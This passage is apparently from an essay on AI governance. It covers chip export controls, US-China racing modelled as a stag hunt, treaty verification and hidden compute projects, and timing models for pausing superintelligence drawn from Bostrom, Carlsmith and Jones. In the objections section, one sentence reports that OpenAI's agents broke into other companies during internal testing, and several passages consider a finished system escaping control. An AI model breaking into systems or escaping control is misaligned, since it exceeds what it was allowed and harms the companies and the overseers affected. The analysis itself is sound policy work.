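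Enforcement has been slow. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, thinks members of both parties in Congress would vote for stronger export controls after the November elections.

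### Two readings of the evidence

The controls clearly reduced China's compute. Their effect on Chinese models is much harder to measure, because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built with as many chips as they wanted.

One reading is that the controls slowed China down, which fits the tenfold compute advantage and eight-month lead that the Institute for Progress credits to the United States. Some China experts quoted in Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) argue that China wouldn't need smuggling on this scale if it had comparable chips of its own. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cites a late-November CNBC report that tighter controls, together with limits on distillation, could widen the gap between the two countries through 2027.

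The controls may instead have helped China learn to manage without American chips. They gave its developers a strong reason to get more out of each chip, and gave its chipmakers a protected market. Tao, who writes for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese analysts who expect demand for cheap AI services to speed up the move to domestic chips. The Chinese government seems to want this move, since it restricted imports of the H20 after the United States lifted its own restrictions on the chip in July 2025.

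Chinese factories hadn't filled the gap by January 2025, when Transformer reported that none of the 50 leading AI computing clusters used Chinese chips. It attributed this partly to separate American controls on chipmaking equipment, which limited the quality and number of chips China could make. That evidence is nearly two years old, but the requests for 3.4 million chips suggest that domestic supply was still far too small in 2026.

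Much of the disagreement is about how Chinese developers got such good models from so little compute. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from sale to China. He made the claim in a post on X, so it deserves caution. If he is right, those models partly reflect evasion of export controls rather than efficiency, and better enforcement could still slow their developers. It would do much less to slow a developer that had learned to use fewer chips.

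Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, complicates both readings. The Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling and Model* (2026) treats it, along with smuggling, as part of a Chinese campaign to acquire American capabilities. A developer that distills an American model saves compute but depends on that model existing. To that extent, slowing American developers would also slow their followers, so a domestic rule would shrink the American lead by less than the usual argument implies.

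Both effects of the controls are probably real. Over a few years the shortage of chips seems to matter more, while over a decade a domestic Chinese chip industry could make the controls useless. The controls slow China but let American developers go as fast as they like, so loss-of-control risk falls only if those developers use their lead for safety or if the controls make an agreement easier to reach. Wiblin thinks stronger controls would improve America's position in negotiating a treaty. But they could also sour relations between the two countries, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counts the new chip curbs among the threats to the recent improvement in those relations.

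### Why each side might hold back

Carlsmith shows that two rivals can sometimes both hold back because, contrary to a common assumption, a country may do worse by racing if its rival doesn't race. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence. One puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

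The choice also depends on how much your country cares about who leads the world afterwards. Suppose it values extinction at 0, a surviving world that it leads at 100, one that its rival leads at 40, and one with shared leadership at 70. (These values are invented.) Then the expected values are:

- Your country builds first: 0.5 × 100 = 50
- The rival builds first: 0.4 × 40 = 16
- Neither rushes: 0.9 × 70 = 63

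If both rush and each is equally likely to finish first, the result is the average of 50 and 16, which is 33.

| | The rival rushes | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Your country rushes | 33 | 50 |
| Your country holds back | 16 | 63 |

Your country does better by matching its rival. If the rival rushes, rushing gives your country 33 rather than 16, and if the rival holds back, holding back gives it 63 rather than 50. In that second case, rushing would win it the leadership but add 40 percentage points of extinction risk. If the same reasoning applies to the rival, both can hold back and neither has a reason to switch.

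In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does, so both rush even though both would prefer restraint. Carlsmith's example is closer to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but each will leave to chase a hare if he expects the other to leave. The main problem is then a lack of trust. Carlsmith warns that a country can cause its rival to cheat by announcing that the rival surely will.

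The result depends on how much restraint reduces the risk. If mutual restraint reduced it only to 30%, it would be worth 0.7 × 70 = 49, slightly less than the 50 from rushing alone, and the example would be a prisoner's dilemma. So someone who doubts that extra time would help safety research much should also doubt that rivals will restrain themselves.

A government that thinks the danger is negligible fits neither pattern. It would rush whatever its rival did and wouldn't want an agreement. This is a serious obstacle at present, since Wiblin describes Trump as strongly opposed to pacing frontier AI development. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, still agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That shows the two governments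 can agree about AI, but it doesn't limit how capable their systems become.

With the values in the table, your country should hold back if it is more than about 57% confident that its rival will too. If it could detect a rival's secret project early enough to catch up almost completely, being cheated would be worth 30 instead of 16, and your country would need to be only about 19% confident. Being able to check on a rival can therefore make restraint reasonable even when there is little trust.

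### What inspectors could check

Large data centres and the supply of chips are the easiest to check. Methods include declarations and inspections, as in other arms control agreements. Carlsmith also mentions technical methods, such as chips that report their location and proof of what a training run did. But the tools for checking how a rival uses its chips aren't ready.

The discouraging record of chip smuggling isn't a good guide to how a treaty would work. Selling restricted American chips is legal in China, so the American government has had to police the trade without Chinese help. Under a treaty that China had signed and wanted to keep, Chinese officials would also be looking for hidden chips. If the Chinese government were cheating, inspectors would have to find hidden chips without its help.

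A hidden project would also have to bring its chips together. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 660,000 of them in one place would need about 460 megawatts before cooling, which would be hard to conceal. The same chips would be much harder to find if they were scattered among hundreds of buyers, but they would also be much less useful for one very large training run.

Research on algorithms leaves no such traces. Carlsmith compares the problem to the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective way to verify compliance. The Soviet Union signed it but ran a huge secret weapons programme across many facilities for years.

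Suppose that everyone else stops, while a secret project keeps a share *s* of the leading developer's compute and goes on improving its algorithms. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every *h* months, the project catches up after

h × log₂(1 ÷ s) months

Carlsmith uses an estimate that *h* is about eight months, with a 95% interval from five to 14. The formula then gives:

| Secret project's share of the leader's compute | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
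|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |
| 0.1% | 4.2 years | 6.6 years | 11.6 years |

Hiding chips and improving algorithms reinforce each other. An agreement that lets a project keep a tenth of the leader's compute may last about two years, while one that limits it to a thousandth may last more than six. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up.

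Governments could make an agreement last longer by lowering its compute limits as algorithms improved. But a limit that halved every eight months would fall to a thousandth of its original level in under seven years, and would eventually cover a lot of ordinary computing.

These figures fit Carlsmith's guess that an agreement could hold for at least a few years, though he adds that secret research could end it sooner. If each country expects the other to keep improving its algorithms, each has a reason to do the same, and both may leave the agreement early or never sign it.

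Countries also need a way to respond if one of them expels inspectors. Carlsmith thinks they may have to back an agreement with the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres, and could even build approved data centres where others could easily strike them. These measures would make promises to comply more believable, but at some risk of war between nuclear-armed countries.

### Who would hold the power

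Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that enforcing it could concentrate power. This objection is fairly weak within one country, because a regulator like the one in his aviation comparison could approve or stop training runs without owning any models. A government could abuse that authority, but it already has similar authority over medicines, banks and nuclear power stations, and courts and elections can restrain it.

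No neutral body plays this role between countries. Rivals might therefore merge their work into one international project, or one country might use overwhelming military power to impose limits on the rest. In both cases, whoever decides what others may build could also control the most powerful AI. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted avoids the worst concentration of power by banning the most capable systems for everyone and giving both the United States and China a veto. It would still give those two governments great influence over what every other country could do with computers.

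Export controls may slow the spread of dangerous systems, but they also let one government decide how much computing power other countries can have. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that the November rule exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters from the new licence requirement in Malaysia, Brazil and the other three countries. Such a company can therefore get chips for a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. President Biden's "AI Diffusion Rule", which the new rule formally replaces, would have gone further. According to Transformer, a leaked draft was meant to keep the largest clusters in most of the world about a year behind the frontier.

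Restraint could also help authoritarian states. Democracies might regulate their own companies while authoritarian rivals didn't, or an agreement might give the rivals time to catch up. If countries had to approve new systems jointly, the leading one might even have to hand over its methods. Carlsmith thinks democracies could easily lose some or all of their lead under a real agreement, although in principle one could keep every country where it is. He also criticises people in AI safety who dismiss this danger. Permanent world domination by a dictatorship with advanced AI would be a catastrophe even if humanity survived.

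Supporters of regulation reply that an unrestricted race also concentrates power. The winner, whether a government or a company, might gain unchallengeable military and economic superiority, with no treaty to limit how it used that advantage. A slower pace would give legislatures, courts and other countries time to build checks on that power. It could also appeal to governments that don't believe humans will lose control of AI but fear that a rival will use it to dominate them.

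This is a good reply to anyone who treats racing as the safe choice for freedom, but it doesn't show that restraint is better. Carlsmith points out that extra time helps safety research more reliably than it helps protect against concentrated power, because researchers rarely lose knowledge during a pause, whereas a government can use the time to entrench itself. The design of an agreement therefore matters a great deal. Splitting oversight among independent bodies, publishing their decisions and making their powers expire unless members renew them would reduce the danger, though a country strong enough to enforce the limits might also be strong enough to ignore those safeguards.

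Domestic rules may also use up a country's lead. If the United States is about eight months ahead, a rule that delayed its developers by two months would leave most of that lead even if China didn't slow down. A two-year halt by the United States alone would probably lose it. Reporting and testing duties that cause little delay are therefore reasonable without China's agreement, but a long halt is hard to justify unless China joins and each side can check what the other is doing.

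## Weighing what delay buys against what it costs

During a delay, people keep dying of diseases that better AI might cure, and the world stays exposed to other dangers. So a delay is worthwhile only if AI becomes safer quickly enough to make up for those harms.

### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding when to have a risky operation. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the patient could die of the disease first. Bostrom asks which launch date for superintelligence people now alive should prefer if they want to live as long as possible.

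He assumes that without superintelligence they would live another 40 years on average, which he models as a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they live another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everybody dies at once.

Suppose the only choice is between launching now and never launching. With a probability *x* of failure, launching gives people more expected years if

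(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

People can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom assumes that research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year. Waiting then lengthens lives until the risk has fallen to

(d − d₁) ÷ (d + r)

Here *d* is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), *d₁* is the rate after a successful one (about 0.0007), and *r* is the speed at which the risk falls. (A fall of 10% a year makes *r* about 0.105.)

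The starting risk doesn't appear in this formula because it affects only how long people have to wait, not the level of risk at which they should launch. If the risk falls by 10% a year, they should launch once it reaches 19%. If it falls by 90% a year, they should wait until it reaches 1%. If it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch at 69%, because too many of them would die waiting for a lower risk.

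Bostrom's formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 1.9 years |

When research reduces the risk quickly, the starting risk hardly affects how long to wait, because most of the danger is soon gone. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. With a starting risk of 50%, no rate of progress justifies waiting more than ten years.

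These results depend on how people value the future. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the table is to launch now. But if people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the centuries they might gain count for much less, and the best wait becomes 29 years. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, launching now is best again. Since reasonable-looking changes like these can move the best date by decades, it would be a mistake to rely on any single date.

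### Why the best pause would be short and late

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a superintelligent system is ready to launch, because researchers can then test the system itself and use its abilities to help them. Before superintelligence is technically possible, they have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. He expects very fast progress for some weeks or months after the system is ready, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the remaining problems get harder.

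Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready. Research then reduces it by 90% a year for three months, 50% a year for the following year, and 10% a year after that. With Bostrom's death rates, the best time to launch is after 15 months, when the risk is down to 5.6%. The same 15-month delay before the system existed, when research was reducing the risk by only 10% a year, would have lowered it to 17.5%.

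This is why Bostrom recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, it is worth speeding up AI development to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner, and then pausing for months or a few years. For a similar reason, Amodei thinks an extra year is worth most shortly before models reach critical capabilities.

Bostrom also considers the case where nobody knows how dangerous the system is, but researchers can run safety tests that a riskier system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results, because a pause with a fixed end date would ignore them. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a 10% risk or an 80% risk, and its chance of failing each test equals its risk. If it passes two tests, the chance that it is the safer kind rises from 50% to about 95%.

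### Objections to the model

Bostrom's model assumes that all the danger from AI comes at launch, so researchers can study a finished superintelligence for a year without it escaping or anyone stealing it. This assumption is hard to accept because OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during internal testing in July 2026. If a finished system is dangerous to keep, a late pause is worth less than Bostrom's figures suggest, and stopping before anyone builds the system is worth more.

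The model also counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom says so, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He notes that the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the share of the population that a launch would kill. His model therefore treats a 90% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 90% of people, though survivors of the second could rebuild and have descendants. Carlsmith calls ignoring future people "a morally glaring omission", and I think that's right if anyone uses the model alone to decide policy.

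The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, adds that the model leaves out most of what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom replies that this disclaimer lets Bostrom disown conclusions that policymakers may still act on.

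Consent would be especially hard to get because people's interests differ. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, someone with the average death rate in Bostrom's model should want to wait 9.4 years. Someone so ill that they have a 10% chance of dying each year should want to wait about four months. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would generally favour an earlier launch, since the old and the sick have the least time left. (They may still prefer a later one for the sake of their grandchildren.)

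Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, which is less than a third of Bostrom's 2.5%. A constant 2.5% gives the right average remaining lifespan for people now alive, but it overstates deaths in the early years because their actual death rate starts low and rises as they age. The lower figure is better for judging a delay of a few years. At a constant 0.75%, the best wait in the same example would rise from 9.4 years to about 20.

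### Carlsmith's break-even rates

Carlsmith's own test is simpler. Even if safe superintelligence ended all other causes of death, the average person would have a 0.75% chance of dying during a year of delay. So for people now alive, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than 0.75 percentage points.

For civilisation as a whole, Carlsmith uses a background risk of 0.1% a year, the same as in the earlier growth example, so another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces AI risk by more than 0.1 percentage points.

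Suppose AI risk is 10% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The risk falls by one percentage point in the first year, 0.9 in the second and 0.81 in the third. In the fourth it would fall by only 0.73, which is too little to justify waiting beyond three years for people who care only about those now alive. If the aim is to protect civilisation, waiting stays worthwhile for 22 years. Much of the disagreement about how long to delay therefore comes from disagreement about how much future generations matter.

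The background risk may also change. If AI makes engineered pandemics more likely and raises the yearly risk to civilisation from 0.1% to 0.3%, the 22 years shrink to 12. But a delay adds only the part of that risk that superintelligence would have removed, and Carlsmith expects the years after a successful launch to be dangerous too.

He thinks safety work could easily reduce risk faster than these break-even rates for at least a few years, if the starting risk is moderately high. That seems plausible, but nobody has measured how fast the risk falls. If the risk starts at 1%, even research that halves it in a year lowers it by only 0.5 percentage points, which meets the break-even rate for civilisation but not the one for people now alive.

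### What growth is worth

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, an economist at Stanford, asks how much risk of extinction that would justify. In his simple model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that people use it, and each of those years carries a fixed risk of extinction. They should keep using it as long as

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption ≤ growth rate ÷ yearly risk

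Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and policymakers' valuations of a life imply that a year of it is worth about $250,000, or about six times as much. If growth is 10% and the yearly risk is 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is ten. Using AI is worthwhile at first because six is less than ten. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less need of further wealth, so the value of a year of life rises relative to consumption. They should stop using AI when that ratio reaches ten.

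How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called gamma. If gamma is one, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich they already are. If gamma is two or more, wellbeing can't rise above a fixed limit, however much the person consumes.

| Gamma | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
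|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

When gamma is two, even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than an average American's life today, so it would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side of Jones's condition falls to five. People should then never use the AI, whichever gamma is correct. With a gamma of one, doubling the risk cuts the time they should use it from 40 years to zero. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so we can't use the model to decide what to do, but it does show how much the answer depends on numbers that nobody knows.

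Jones finds one important exception to the caution in the lower rows. If AI also reduces death rates, even people with a high gamma may accept large risks. A rich person has little use for another television but still wants more years of life, and a year lost to cancer is as bad as a year lost to AI. In both Jones's model and Bostrom's, the case for taking large risks rests much more on medicine than on wealth.

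Governments could also pay to speed up safety research. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) points out that the United States gave up about 4% of its economic output during the Covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, that amount would justify spending about 5% of output a year, provided the spending worked.

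In most of the cases he modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk was justified even if future generations were given no weight. Stanford's business school puts that at more than $310 billion a year for the United States (Stanford GSB, 2026).

Money that speeds up safety research can reduce risk more than a longer delay. In Bostrom's model with a 50% starting risk, if the remaining risk falls by 50% a year instead of 10%, the best delay drops from 9.4 years to 3.9 and the risk at launch drops from 19% to 3.4%. But some safety work has to happen in sequence, and no budget can speed it up that much.

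### When only some developers slow down

Bostrom's and Carlsmith's calculations so far assume that everyone waits. A real rule leaks, and it may put a less careful developer in front. A simple formula takes account of both:

net fall in risk = (g − b) × T × (1 − L) − S

- *g* is the fall in AI risk from each year of safety work, in percentage points.
- *b* is the yearly background risk that advanced AI would have removed.
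- *T* is the delay the government intends, in years.
- *L* is leakage, as a share of that delay.
- *S* is the risk added if a less careful developer takes the lead.

Suppose a year of safety work lowers the risk by 0.5 points, background risk is 0.1 points a year, and a government imposes a two-year delay. If half of it leaks away, the world gets only one extra year, and the gain is

(0.5 − 0.1) × 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 points

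Now suppose the rule has a 10% chance of letting a more careless developer take the lead, which would add five points of risk. That adds 0.5 points of expected risk, so the rule raises risk by 0.1 points overall. It would break even if the chance were 8%.

The objection that rivals will undo some of the gain is much weaker than the objection that a worse rival will take the lead. If safety work outweighs the background risk, leakage by itself can only shrink the gain. Even at 90% leakage, the gain in the example is 0.08 points. A worse leader can turn the gain into a loss, and so can a fixed harm, such as a diplomatic crisis, that the country suffers however well the rule works.

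A longer delay might not make the rule worthwhile, because a country that waits longer is more likely to fall behind. If the chance of losing the lead stayed at 10%, the rule would break even at two and a half years. But if each year of intended delay raised that chance by 5 percentage points, it would add 0.25 points of risk and remove only 0.2, so no length of delay would be worthwhile.

The formula is crude. It treats the rate of safety progress as constant, though Bostrom has good reasons to expect it to vary, and it leaves out what a government learns along the way. It also assumes that the new leader is more careless than the restricted developer. If the restricted developer was the more careless of the two, a change of leader would make the world safer, and *S* would be negative.

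### Adding medicine and growth

The formula so far leaves out the ordinary benefits of AI that a delay would postpone. To include them, we have to express them in the same units. If we count only people now alive, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths.

If general-purpose AI would prevent 1% of the world's deaths, a year without it means 600,000 more deaths. That is a terrible loss, but in expected deaths it equals less than 0.01 percentage points of extinction risk. In the example, each year of effective delay lowers that risk by 0.4 points. AI would have to prevent 32 million deaths a year, more than half of the world's total, to outweigh that benefit, and it could only do so by coming close to ending disease and ageing. Someone who expects superintelligence to achieve this soon after its launch can reasonably reject a delay that someone with more modest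 hopes would accept.

Lost growth can matter more. In Jones's model, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption, so making everyone permanently 1% poorer is as bad as adding about 0.17 percentage points of extinction risk (1 ÷ 6). If a year of delay left people permanently 0.5% poorer, the loss would be equivalent to less than 0.1 points. If it left them 3% poorer, the loss would be equivalent to 0.5 points, and the delay would no longer be worthwhile. The loss is smaller if the economy later catches up.

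People who expect AI to bring explosive growth should therefore count delay as a large loss. But Jones points out that AI is most likely to threaten humanity's existence in the same scenarios where it would greatly raise living standards. So it would be inconsistent to combine the growth from an optimistic scenario with the risk from one in which AI changes little.

### Comparing three rules

Suppose background risk and lost benefits each cost 0.1 points a year, and a more careless leader would add five points of risk. The formula can then compare a short pause once a dangerous system exists with a five-year compute cap:

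| Rule | Fall in AI risk per year | Intended delay | Leakage | Chance of a worse leader | Net fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late pause by the leading country | 3 points | 6 months | 20% | 2% | 1.0 points |
| Compute cap in one country | 0.5 points | 5 years | 60% | 20% | −0.4 points |
| The same cap under a treaty | 0.5 points | 5 years | 20% | 2% | 1.1 points |

These inputs are invented, but they reflect Bostrom's argument that time gained late in AI development is worth more than time gained early, and the finding that the United States leads China by roughly eight months. A six-month pause is shorter than that lead, but a five-year cap is much longer.

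The cap does harm when one country adopts it alone and good under a treaty, because the treaty also stops rivals. Safety research is equally productive in both cases. Even with rivals stopped, the treaty takes five years to achieve about as much as the late pause does in six months. A longer treaty could achieve more if safety research continued at the same pace, as supporters of a long halt assume it would.

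The late pause depends on somebody recognising the right moment. If the government acts too early, when a year of work reduces the risk by just 0.5 points, the same pause gains only 0.02 points. Bostrom warns that people who see a pause achieve nothing may refuse to support a later one that would have helped. If the government acts too late, the system may already be out of its developer's control.

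Who imposes the pause also matters. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but it might exempt national security and push development into military projects with less public oversight. He thinks a worldwide ban that also covered governments could avoid that problem. But the ban could become permanent, because nobody would be left to carry on the work and each generation of leaders might find its own reasons to wait.

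Compute rules could help countries carry out a late pause. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese developers were equally advanced when dangerous systems were about to appear, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period. Inspectors could check that the biggest data centres were idle. This would limit compute for only a few months.

A reporting threshold hardly delays anyone, so *T* is close to zero and any gain has to come from how people act on the reports. If there is a 5% chance that the reports reveal a danger whose repair lowers the risk by one percentage point, the expected gain is 0.05 points. That is small next to the other figures in the table, but it means four million fewer expected deaths, which easily justifies the paperwork. A threshold is also very unlikely to change who leads. If nobody reads the reports, the gain disappears, but a badly designed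 cap can increase the risk.
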